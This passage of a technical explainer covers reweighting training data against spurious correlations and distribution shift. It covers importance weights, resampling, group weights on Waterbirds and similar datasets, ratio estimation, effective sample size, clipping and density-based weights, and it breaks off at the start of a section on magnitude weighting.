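# Reweighting training data: how weights are chosen, and whether they help a model learn the intended concept

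## What reweighting does and what it is meant to fix

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. People use it when their data does not contain different kinds of examples in the proportions they want. For instance, if nearly every duck in a collection of bird photographs is on water, a model can label most of the photographs correctly from the water alone. Reweighting gives the few ducks on land more weight, so that errors on them add more to the training loss. The method needs no new data, only a weight for each example. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the weights and making them matter during training.

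### The weighted loss

A model has parameters θ, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's prediction for an input x gets further from the correct label y. Ordinary training averages the loss over all n examples and looks for the θ with the lowest average. The standard name for this is empirical risk minimization, or ERM:

ERM loss = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a non-negative number wᵢ, its weight:

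weighted loss = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

When every weight is 1, the weighted loss is the same as the ERM loss. An example with weight 3 contributes as much as three copies of itself, and an example with weight 0 contributes nothing. Only the ratios between weights affect where the minimum lies, since doubling all of them doubles the loss everywhere.

Choosing weights for the training examples amounts to choosing which distribution to train on. Suppose the examples z come from a distribution P, and each has a weight w(z). As Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimizing the weighted loss under P is the same as minimizing the unweighted loss under another distribution Q, where Q(z) is proportional to w(z)P(z). The weighted loss sums P(z)w(z)ℓ(θ; z) over all z, and P(z)w(z) equals Q(z) times a constant that does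 not depend on θ, so the same θ minimizes both losses. Q is called the target distribution. Anyone who knows Q in advance can set each weight to Q(z)/P(z), the importance weight.

### Why weighting and sampling are the same in expectation

The other way to make an example count for more is to show it to the model more often. Neural networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent. The program draws an example at random, computes the gradient gᵢ of its loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The weight can either multiply gᵢ or set how often the program draws the example.

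- **Scale the loss.** Draw each example with probability 1/n and multiply its gradient by wᵢ. The expected gradient is (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ.
- **Change the sampling.** Draw example i with probability wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the weights, and leave its gradient alone. The expected gradient is (1/W) Σᵢ wᵢgᵢ.

The two sums differ only by the factor W/n, the average weight. If the weights average 1, the expected gradients are identical. Otherwise, changing the step size compensates for the difference.

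Changing how often each example comes up is called resampling. Upsampling repeats rare examples, and subsampling discards common ones. Subsampling matches reweighting a little less closely. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which the program picks the reduced set once, before training, and keeps it. The expected gradient is right when averaged over all the sets the program might have picked, but each run trains on only one of them.

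Resampling and reweighting can have equal expectations and still behave differently in a single run. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider a population of two groups in proportions a₁ and a₂ and a dataset that contains them in proportions f₁ and f₂. The correct weights are a₁/f₁ and a₂/f₂. Group i adds to the variance of the gradient in proportion to aᵢ under resampling and aᵢ²/fᵢ under reweighting. If the second group is 60% of the population and 10% of the data, these values are 0.6 and 3.6. The value is higher under reweighting because the group appears in one draw in ten and each appearance produces a step six times the normal size, while under resampling it appears in six draws in ten and the steps are normal.

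Large, rare steps can throw training out of a good solution. In a toy problem with one parameter and two valleys, and with the proportions just given, An and colleagues started a weighted run close to the lower valley, and within a few steps it ended up in the higher one. A resampled run with the same step size stayed near the lower valley, even though it started further away. In experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning, they again found that resampling did better than reweighting. An appendix to *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also gives lower variance as the reason oversampling is observed to be more stable than reweighting in deep learning. So the equivalence is reliable for working out which solution has the lowest loss, but less reliable for predicting whether a particular run will get there, especially when some weights are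 large.

### Concepts, shortcuts and groups

Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues built to illustrate the problem, is the standard example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

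The intended concept is the rule the designer wants the model to learn, which here is to recognize the bird by its body. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the concept. A group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so this dataset has four groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Weight that equalizes the groups |
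|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 26 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 86 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 4.5 |

The second and third rows are the minority groups, which are rare in training and have backgrounds that usually appear with the other label. The last column is one divided by the group's share, a common choice of weight that makes all four groups contribute equally to the loss. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Subsampling to get the same balance would keep 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795.

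Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the concept. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The average can stay high because misclassifying 40% of a group that makes up 1.2% of the images lowers it by only half a point.

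Worst-group accuracy is indirect evidence of whether a model has learned the intended concept. A model that relies on the background will score badly on groups where the background is misleading, but a model can also score badly on a group because its images are hard to classify or its labels are wrong. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels.

Three other datasets are common in this research. One is CelebA, which has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, with blond or non-blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, a model trained with ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

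CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) scores models separately on eight overlapping identities, while Hill and colleagues and several others merge the eight into one yes-or-no feature, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

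MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. In the training data, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 pairs have a second sentence that contains a negation word and follows from the first.

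### A worked example

A small example shows how weights can change which of two rules has the lower weighted error. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 950 of 1,000 bird images and disagrees in the other 50. A rule based on the background is wrong on those 50. A rule based on body shape is wrong on 10% of both groups, because some birds are small, blurred or facing away. It makes 95 errors among the 950 and 5 among the 50, or 100 in all.

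Unweighted training therefore favours the background rule, which makes 50 errors, over the body-shape rule, which makes 100. If each of the 50 disagreeing images has weight w and the others keep weight 1, the weighted error count is 50w for the background rule and 95 + 5w for the body-shape rule.

| Weight w on the 50 images | Background rule: 50w | Body-shape rule: 95 + 5w | Lower count |
|---|---|---|---|
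| 1 | 50 | 100 | Background |
| 2 | 100 | 105 | Background |
| 2.11 | 105.6 | 105.6 | Tie |
| 5 | 250 | 120 | Body shape |
| 19 | 950 | 190 | Body shape |

The tie comes from solving 50w = 95 + 5w, which gives w = 95/45, or about 2.1. At w = 19, the two parts of the dataset have equal total weight. The background rule is then right exactly half the time, so the background carries no information about the label in the target distribution. But the preference flips at the tie, well before w = 19, so weights of 5 and 15 give the same rule in this example.

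The general formula is useful for seeing what drives the result. If a share p of the images disagree with the background and the body-shape rule has error rate e in every group, the flip comes at

w = e(1 − p) / (p(1 − e))

With p at 5% and e at 30%, the required weight rises to about 8.1. With e at 4%, it drops below 1, and no reweighting is necessary because the body-shape rule already makes fewer errors than the shortcut. The problem therefore arises when the images that expose the shortcut are rare and the intended concept is also harder to get right than the shortcut.

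This reasoning assumes that the model must use one rule for all 1,000 images. Many modern networks don't have to, because they are overparameterized and have enough capacity to fit every training example exactly. Such a model can use the background for 950 images and memorize the other 50 from incidental details of each photograph. Its weighted error count is then zero whatever w is. A model that uses body shape and memorizes the 100 exceptions to that rule also reaches zero, so the weights no longer favor either solution.

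In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give roughly this explanation for why reweighting affects small and large models differently. A small model that relies on the spurious feature has a high training loss on the upweighted minority groups, which pushes it towards the intended concept. A large model can reach zero training error whether it relies on the spurious feature or the intended concept. Which one it relies on depends on the tendencies of the model and the training algorithm, and this is largely why the effect of reweighting fades in large networks.

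### No weighting can replace a missing example

There is a more basic limit, and it holds for models of every size. Write b for the background rule and c for the concept. The difference between their weighted losses is

(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (ℓ(b; xᵢ, yᵢ) − ℓ(c; xᵢ, yᵢ))

Any image on which the two rules give the same prediction adds zero to this sum, whatever its weight. If the rules agree on every training image, the sum is zero under every weighting.

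Suppose that all the waterbirds in the training set are on water and all the landbirds are on land. A perfect body-shape rule and the background rule both make no errors, so no choice of weights can favor one over the other. If the body-shape rule is imperfect, the background rule fits the training set slightly better, because it still gets every image right. Weighting can at best produce a tie, by giving zero weight to the images that the body-shape rule gets wrong.

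The target distribution has the same limit. Q(z) is proportional to w(z)P(z), so an example with probability zero in training still has probability zero under any choice of weights. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem called attribute generalization, in which some value of an attribute occurs in testing but never in training. Three of the 12 datasets in its benchmark have this problem, and in one of them, NICO++, the smallest group has no training images. A model's predictions for such a group depend on which features it happened to learn. To rule out the shortcut, someone has to collect or construct images that break the link, or use another source of information about the concept.

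Waterbirds is close to this limit. A weight of 86 makes the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land, but there are still only 56 photographs. If those photographs happened to share some other quirk, the weights would also make the model more likely to rely on it.

### Three kinds of shift

Training data can differ from the target in several ways, which call for different weights.

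- **Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and label stays fixed. More of the photographs are now taken at dusk, say, but a given photograph would still get the same label.
- **Label shift** is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. Migration brings in more waterbirds, and they look like the old ones.
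- **A change in group proportions** leaves each group as it was and alters the mixture. In symbols, the training distribution is Σ α_g P_g and the target is Σ β_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples in group g and only the shares differ.

Waterbirds is mainly a case of the last. Landbirds make up about 77% of its training images and about 78% of its test images, so the label proportions barely change, but the link between label and background does. In training, 98% of the images with a land background show a landbird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the figure is about 78%, the same as the overall share of landbirds, and the background doesn't help predict the label. Weights that depend only on the label would leave the link in place within each class, so the weights in the table above also depend on the background.

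The categories overlap in practice. If the input is the whole image and the bird determines the label, the change in Waterbirds also counts as covariate shift. Yang and colleagues use a finer classification and find three of their four kinds of shift in Waterbirds: a spurious correlation, an imbalance between backgrounds and an imbalance between labels. They trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms, several of them reweighting or resampling schemes, and found that existing methods improve accuracy on rare groups for some kinds of shift but not others.

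## Choosing weights when the target distribution is known

Sometimes the designer knows what mixture of examples the model should handle. A hospital may know the ages of its patients, even though most of its training scans come from people younger than them. Someone building a bird classifier can decide that each background should appear equally often with each kind of bird. The right weight for each example is then its importance weight, the ratio of its target probability to its training probability. The practical difficulties are estimating this ratio and handling examples for which it is very large.

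### Why the ratio is the right weight

Write p(z) for the probability of an example z in the training distribution and q(z) for its probability in the target distribution. For any fixed parameters θ, the expected value of the weighted loss on a training example is

Σ p(z) · [q(z)/p(z)] · ℓ(θ; z) = Σ q(z) ℓ(θ; z)

The p(z) in front cancels the p(z) in the weight, leaving the average loss under the target distribution. With continuous data, an integral replaces the sum, as in the derivation in Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Each training example's weighted loss has this expectation, so the average over n examples does too. The weighted loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss. It can be too high or too low on one training set, but the errors average out to zero over many. This holds for a θ chosen in advance. After training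 has picked a θ that makes the weighted loss small, the weighted loss on those same examples will usually be too low, as in ordinary training.

The ratio often simplifies. An example's probability is the probability of its input x times the probability of its label y given that input. Under covariate shift, the second factor is the same in training and target, so it cancels and leaves q(x)/p(x). Under label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y). When only the group proportions change, the weight is the group's target share divided by its training share, so raising a group from 5% to 50% requires a weight of 10, and lowering one from 95% to 50% requires about 0.53.

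The cancellation requires p(z) to be positive wherever q(z) is. The reverse doesn't matter, because examples that never occur in the target get weight zero. If the condition fails, part of the target is missing from the sum, and the weighted loss differs from the target loss by exactly the loss on that part. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the loss is always positive, the weighted loss is then lower than the target loss for every model.

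They illustrate the danger with points spread over a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data cover only the two left squares, red above and blue below, while the target covers all four. The correct weight is 1/2 everywhere in the training data, so weighting changes nothing. The classifier does well if the right-hand squares have the same colors as the left, but if the colors are swapped, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Their remedy uses a small labelled sample from the target. A one-class support vector machine, which outlines the region where the training data lie, splits this sample in two. The examples inside the region help to estimate the weights, and those outside go directly into training with their own loss term.

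### From survey totals to fitted models

The idea of dividing by a probability comes from survey statistics. Suppose a survey interviews one in 10 villagers and one in 1,000 city residents to estimate the country's total income. Each villager in the sample stands for 10 people and each city resident for 1,000. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the general rule for samples drawn without replacement, and Hansen and Hurwitz had published the analogous result for draws with replacement in 1943. *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* writes the estimate as the sum of y_k/π_k over the sample, where y_k is person k's income and π_k is the probability that person k enters the sample. Person k contributes y_k/π_k with probability π_k and nothing otherwise, so the expected contribution is y_k, provided π_k is above zero. In terms of importance weights, the target distribution q gives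 everyone in the country equal probability, so the weight is proportional to 1/π_k.

An unweighted survey total of income will be wrong, however large the sample is, if the sampling favors high or low incomes. A fitted model doesn't always need weights. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the need for them depends on whether the model class contains the true model.

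If the true relation is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, any line will be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) gives an example in which the training inputs cluster around 1 and the test inputs around 2, on a stretch where the curve bends. An unweighted line follows the curve near 1 and misses it near 2, however much training data there is. With importance weights, the line converges to the best one for the test inputs. Shimodaira proved that in this situation the ratio q(x)/p(x) is the optimal weight as the sample grows.

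When the model class does contain the truth, the weights are unnecessary. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives a short argument for this. With negative log-likelihood as the loss, the true parameters give the lowest expected loss at each input x, so they also give the lowest average over any distribution of inputs, whether p or q. Weighted and unweighted training therefore converge to the same answer as the sample grows, and with finite data the weights only add noise. Shimodaira found that equal weights are optimal in this case, and that with moderate samples the best choice lies between equal weights and the full ratio.

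A large network may still need its training examples weighted, even though it can represent almost anything. Tian's argument establishes that the true parameters minimize the training loss, but not that they are the only ones that do. An overparameterized network may have many near-perfect solutions, and the classical results don't determine which one it will reach.

### Estimating the ratio

For classes and groups, the weights can be calculated from counts. Each example's weight is its group's target share divided by the group's share of the training set. If the counts come from the training set, the weighted data match the target proportions exactly, even if the sample was slightly unrepresentative of its source. This method requires group labels, which the dataset may lack for attributes such as lighting or writing style.

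If there are no groups to count but the designer has unlabelled inputs from the target, the designer can estimate q(x)/p(x) directly. Estimating p and q separately and then dividing works badly. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* explains that densities are hard to estimate, and that dividing one rough estimate by another tends to give poor weights.

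A classifier can avoid both densities. Put n_p training inputs and n_q target inputs into one pool, and train a classifier to tell which source each came from. Let c(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the target. Around any x, the pool contains target and training inputs in the proportion n_q·q(x) to n_p·p(x), so a well-trained classifier's odds, c(x)/(1 − c(x)), equal that proportion. Rearranging gives

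q(x)/p(x) = (n_p/n_q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x))

With 1,000 training photographs and 200 target photographs, a training photograph with c(x) = 1/2 gets a weight of 5, and one with c(x) = 1/6 gets a weight of 1. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) develops this kind of approach, estimating the weights and training the final model in a single optimization problem.

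The weights are very sensitive to the classifier's confidence. With pools of equal size, a change in c(x) from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99. Irrelevant differences between the two sources can also distort the weights. If the target photographs come from a newer camera, the classifier may separate the sources almost perfectly by image resolution. Nearly all the training images then get weights close to zero, and the few that resemble the new camera's output dominate training.

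Kernel mean matching avoids the classifier too and solves for the weights themselves. It describes each input by a list of features φ(x), then chooses weights that bring the weighted average of the training features as close as possible to the average of the target features:

minimize ‖(1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ)‖²

Here the xᵢ are the n training inputs and the x′ⱼ are m inputs from the target. If φ(x) were just x and x², the method would match the mean and variance. In practice, it uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, in place of a much longer list of features. With a suitably rich kernel, two distributions have the same feature average only if they are identical. Finding the weights is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that software solves reliably, and it usually includes an upper limit on each weight. In *Covariate shift and local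 learning by distribution matching*, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) found that reweighting helped most, and most consistently, when the learning algorithm produced a model simpler than the data might suggest. This fits Shimodaira's result, since an overly simple model is the case in which weights change the answer even with unlimited data.

Raw pixels are a poor basis for either method when the data are images. Good features come from a trained network, but the weights are supposed to be ready before the network is trained. Fang and colleagues address this with dynamic importance weighting, which re-estimates the weights on each small batch during training, using the network's current losses or hidden-layer outputs, so that the weights and the features improve together. They also note that no known way of estimating importance weights is unbiased. The weighted loss still approaches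 the right value as the data grow, as long as the estimated weights approach the true ratio, but it is no longer guaranteed to be right on average for a finite sample, as it is with the true ratio.

All of these methods for unlabelled inputs assume that the relation between input and label stays put. If that relation changes as well, unlabelled target data are generally not enough, because two targets can contain identical photographs and label them differently. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, get further by restricting how the distribution can change. They assume that the logarithm of the weight is a linear function of some features T(x), with separate coefficients for each label:

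w(x, y) = exp(θ_y · T(x) + α_y)

Maity and colleagues choose the coefficients so that the weighted training inputs match the target inputs. More than one set of coefficients can do this. In one of their examples, swapping the class names leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The solution is unique if every class has a varied enough set of inputs that occur only with that class, such as photographs that could only show a waterbird. They report good results on Waterbirds without group labels, but the method needs unlabelled photographs from the target, and the target has to overlap with the training data.

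### Weights from counts

Most people who reweight by class or group use a simple function of the counts. If group g has n_g examples, a common family is

w_g ∝ n_g^(−γ)

The group's total weight is then proportional to n_g^(1−γ). With γ = 0, every example has the same weight, which is ERM. With γ = 1, each example's weight is the inverse of its group's frequency, and all groups have equal totals. With γ = 1/2, each example's weight is the inverse square root of that frequency, so a group that is 100 times rarer has a tenth of the common group's total, instead of a hundredth as under ERM.

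Sugiyama and colleagues discuss a more general version in which the importance weight is raised to a power between 0 and 1. The two versions are the same when the target has equal groups. Sugiyama and colleagues describe the power as a way to balance consistency (reaching the right answer with unlimited data) against stability on the available data. An intermediate value such as 1/2 is therefore a compromise for when data is limited, although how large networks train provides a separate argument for it.

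Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019) propose another compromise in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. Their reasoning is that new examples of a common class increasingly repeat what earlier ones already covered. Suppose a class has room for N distinct examples, and each new one either falls on ground already covered or adds one unit. If the first n − 1 examples cover E units, the next is new with probability 1 − E/N, so the expected coverage after n examples is 1 + βE, where β = (N − 1)/N. Starting from a single example, this adds up to

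E_n = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β)

The weight for each class is proportional to 1/E_n, where E_n is the class's effective number. At β = 0, E_n is 1 for every class, so the weights are equal. As β approaches 1, E_n approaches n and the weights become inverse frequencies. Nobody knows N, so in practice β is another number to tune. The formula also uses the same β for every class, although some classes are surely more varied than others. Methods that measure density in a feature space try to observe directly how crowded a class's examples are.

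Both formulas depend on frequency alone. When the worry is a shortcut, a more precise target is one in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label. Let a be the spurious feature, such as the background. Giving each example the weight

w(a, y) = P(a)P(y)/P(a, y)

turns the joint distribution P(a, y) into P(a)P(y), which means that the background and the label are independent. These independence weights leave the overall share of each label and each background as it was. Equal group weights also make the two independent, but they force every label and every background to be equally common as well. The two schemes agree, up to a constant, only when the labels are already equally common in training and so are the values of the spurious feature.

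Waterbirds is far from that, because 77% of its training images show landbirds and 74% have land in the background. The table compares each group's share of the total weight. The last column is for a third target, which keeps the training proportions of landbirds and waterbirds but puts half of each on land and half on water.

| Group | Training data | Equal groups | Independence | Half of each bird on each background |
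|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 25% | 56.9% | 38.4% |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 25% | 19.9% | 38.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 25% | 17.2% | 11.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 25% | 6.0% | 11.6% |

All three targets break the link between background and label, but they differ in what else they change. The last is close to the mixture in the Waterbirds test set, so it is the natural choice for average test accuracy. Equal groups give the rarest combination more weight, which suits someone who cares about worst-group accuracy. But they also raise waterbirds from less than a quarter of the data to half, which tends to distort the trained model's probabilities. Independence weights oddly make waterbirds on water the smallest group, so a designer who chooses them to preserve the overall proportions should check that this group still has enough weight.

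### What large weights cost

A weighted average of 1,000 examples is usually less precise than an ordinary average of 1,000 examples, because a few of them do much of the work. The effective sample size measures the loss. If the examples are independent and their values all have variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m examples has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

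m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Statisticians usually credit this formula to Leslie Kish, who worked on survey sampling. It is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' similarly named effective number, which is a guess about how much the examples of a class overlap.

In a dataset with 950 majority examples and 50 minority examples, setting γ = 1 gives each minority example 19 times the weight of a majority example. The weights sum to 950 + 50 × 19 = 1,900 and their squares sum to 950 + 50 × 361 = 19,000, so the effective sample size is 1,900²/19,000 = 190. The table gives the same calculation for the other schemes.

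| Scheme | Minority weight relative to majority | Minority share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 2.5 | 11.8% | 912 |
| γ = 1/2 | 4.4 | 18.7% | 718 |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 12.6 | 39.8% | 281 |
| γ = 1 | 19 | 50% | 190 |

The effective sample size falls more steeply towards the bottom of the table. Raising γ from 0 to 1/2 nearly quadruples the minority's share and reduces the effective sample size by 28%, while raising it to 1 removes most of what is left. Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on how hard the intended concept is. In the earlier example with the same group sizes, a relative weight of about 2.1 was enough to favor a body-shape rule with 10% errors, so γ = 1/2 is more than enough. With 30% errors, the threshold was about 8.1, which γ = 1/2 does not reach.

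Adding majority images would barely help, because with equal group weights the effective sample size for two groups is always below four times the size of the smaller one. Even an unlimited supply of majority images would raise it only from 190 to 200, whereas ten more minority images would raise it to about 226. Subsampling to 50 images per group would give an effective sample size of 100, so weighting all the data is better on this measure.

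On Waterbirds, equal group weights reduce the effective sample size of the 4,795 training images to 652, compared with 1,192 for independence weights and 912 for the third target in the earlier table. These figures are only a rough guide to training, because they describe the precision of an average whose terms all have the same variance, and because a network can still learn what a wing looks like from images with very small weights.

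The loss of precision can outweigh the benefit of a better target. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that use weights to make all the input features independent of each other, without needing to know which are spurious. In a simulation where the useful features were strongly correlated, a method that removes linear correlations between features produced a larger error in the fitted coefficients than unweighted least squares did with 1,000 examples (1.43 against 0.90), but a smaller one with 2,000 (0.69 against 0.82). Removing every correlation sacrifices more precision than necessary, since many of the correlations are harmless. Yu and colleagues reduce the variance by averaging weights estimated from several random starting points. This lowered the coefficient error in both cases, but with 1,000 examples it was still 1.31, well above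 the 0.90 for unweighted least squares.

### Clipping

Estimated weights are often reasonable for most examples and very large for a few. Suppose 999 examples have weight 1 and one has weight 100. That one example has 9% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 110. If it is mislabelled, or if its weight comes from a slightly overconfident classifier, the damage is considerable. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. Here, a cap of 10 raises the effective sample size to about 926.

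The price is bias, because the weighted loss no longer estimates the target loss. With clipped weights its expected value is

Σ min(q(z), c·p(z)) ℓ(θ; z)

so any example whose target probability exceeds c times its training probability counts for less than it should. Suppose ducks on land make up 0.1% of the training data and 5% of the target. Their importance weight is 50. With a cap of 20 they count as 2% of the target instead of 5%. If the model gets 40% of them wrong, they should add 2 percentage points to the estimated error rate and they add only 0.8. The estimate is 1.2 points too low, and it could never be more than 3 points too low on their account, even if the model got all of them wrong.

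In training, clipping amounts to choosing a target closer to the data. It lowers only the largest weights, whereas raising the weights to a power γ compresses all of them, so clipping makes sense when a few weights are suspect. With only two groups, the methods differ little. For example, capping the minority's relative weight of 19 at 5 gives the minority 20.8% of the total weight and leaves an effective sample size of about 655, which is close to the result with γ = 1/2. The bias from clipping falls on the rare examples that reweighting was meant to help, so a tight cap can undo the correction.

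Validation data can help choose the cap or the power, but the validation errors must also represent the target distribution. In the experiment with the straight line and the curve, Sugiyama and colleagues picked the power from 11 values between 0 and 1, repeating the procedure 1,000 times. The average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation, which scores each candidate on held-out training data. It fell to 0.077 when they multiplied the held-out errors by the importance weights, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing with the test data themselves. The validation errors need the full, unclipped weights, because clipping would hide the bias that the comparison is meant to detect. Full weights also make the validation score noisy, so with only a handful of minority examples held out, it may not distinguish one cap from another.

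## Choosing weights from the geometry of the data

The weighting methods described so far require either group labels or some knowledge of the target. A designer who has neither can still choose weights based on how close the training examples are to one another. A thousand nearly identical photographs of one duck pond add little that ten of them would not, which is a reason to give tightly clustered examples less weight. This requires only a way to measure the distance between any two examples. For images and text, the distance usually comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained network computes for each example, with similar examples getting similar lists.

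### Inverse-density weights

The most direct scheme gives each example the weight

w(x) ∝ 1/p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the training inputs around x. This is the importance weight q(x)/p(x) for a target q that is uniform over the whole domain of possible inputs. It doesn't require a sample from the target, but it does require a reason to want a uniform one.

Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, offer a reason. They suppose that the designer knows only that the test distribution will be fairly spread out. They measure spread by entropy H, which is highest for the uniform distribution u. The distributionally diverse risk of a classifier f is its error on the worst test distribution that is spread out enough:

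r(f; γ) = max E_q[ℓ(f(x), f*(x))] over all q with H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ

Here f* gives the correct labels and γ sets how concentrated the test distribution may be. A distribution that is uniform over a fraction s of the domain has entropy log(1/s) below the maximum. So γ = log 2, or about 0.69, allows any test distribution that is uniform over half the domain, along with non-uniform ones of the same entropy. At γ = 0 only the uniform distribution over the whole domain is allowed, and as γ grows the risk approaches the error on the worst input.

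Loukas and colleagues prove that uniform training data minimize this risk for every γ, if the classifier reaches the same error rate (below one half) whatever distribution it trains on. To see why, suppose the domain has ten equal regions, with 91% of the training data in one region and 1% in each of the others. A classifier with 5% error on this distribution could be wrong everywhere in five of the sparse regions, which make up half the domain. With γ = log 2, a test distribution can lie entirely in those five regions, where the error is 100%. With uniform training data, 5% error means the classifier is wrong on 5% of the domain. The entropy constraint lets a test distribution put at most about 45% of its probability on an area that small, so the error is at most about 45%.

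That is a much better guarantee, but 45% error is still poor, and the guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. If the test distribution covers half the range of each of ten independent features, γ is 10 log 2. Loukas and colleagues' bound is then uninformative unless the error on uniform data is below about 0.1%.

The theorem also compares the worst classifiers with a given error rate, and a trained network is unlikely to be one of them. The network may do well in a sparse region because the rule that works in the dense region also works there. Loukas and colleagues note that the theorem does not account for the data representation, the type of model, how the model is trained, or errors from a finite sample. The theorem also matters less when the designer knows something about the test distribution.

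Weighting uneven data is a substitute for collecting uniform data, but the weighted training error can differ from the error on uniform data. In a second theorem, the possible gap between the two grows with the largest weight and with how sharply the weights change between nearby inputs. This is a reason to clip the weights or raise them to a power below 1.

### Balancing clusters

Estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions is hard. It is easier to cluster the examples and count how many are in each cluster. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts by placing k centroids among the examples. It then assigns each example to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its examples, and repeats these two steps until little changes. Each example then gets the weight 1/n_c, where n_c is the size of its cluster, or the designer draws the same number of examples from every cluster.

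Drawing the same number of examples from each k-means cluster still favors dense regions, because k-means puts more centroids where there are more data. With many clusters in d dimensions, the density of centroids is roughly proportional to p^(d/(d+2)), where p is the density of the data. In two dimensions the exponent is 1/2, so a region 100 times as dense as another of the same size gets about ten times as many clusters, and therefore about ten times as many examples.

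Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) developed a hierarchical version, in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, that reduces this imbalance. Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, adapted it to microscope images of tissue. The steps are:

1. Compute an embedding of every example with a pretrained network.
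2. Run k-means on the embeddings with a large number of clusters.
3. Treat the centroids as a new dataset, in which each cluster counts once whatever its size, and run k-means on them with fewer clusters. Repeat this until only a small number of top-level clusters remain.
4. Divide the sampling budget N among the top-level clusters. If cluster i contains s_i examples, find the number n for which Σ min(n, s_i) is closest to N, and take min(n, s_i) examples from each cluster.
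5. Divide each cluster's allocation among the clusters below it in the same way. At the bottom level, draw examples at random.

For instance, if three top-level clusters contain 1,000, 200 and 50 examples and the budget is 300, then n = 125. The first two clusters supply 125 examples each, and the third supplies all 50. Once a small cluster runs out, a larger budget makes the sample less balanced.

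Repeating k-means on the centroids helps because each round multiplies the exponent by d/(d+2). After four rounds in two dimensions, the exponent is 1/16, and a region 100 times as dense gets only about 1.3 times as many centroids. In 20 dimensions, the exponent is still 0.68 after four rounds, and the same region gets about 23 times as many. The formula is only approximate when there are few clusters, but it suggests that the method flattens complicated data much less than a two-dimensional example would suggest.

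### The magnitude weighting

A third scheme uses the distances without fitting a density or choosing clusters. It comes from magnitude, a mathematical measure of the effective number of distinct points in a set. Let d_ij be the distance between examples i and j, and define a matrix of similarities

Z_ij = exp(−d_ij)

so that the similarity is 1 between an example and itself and close to 0 between distant examples. The weights are the solution of

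Zw = 1

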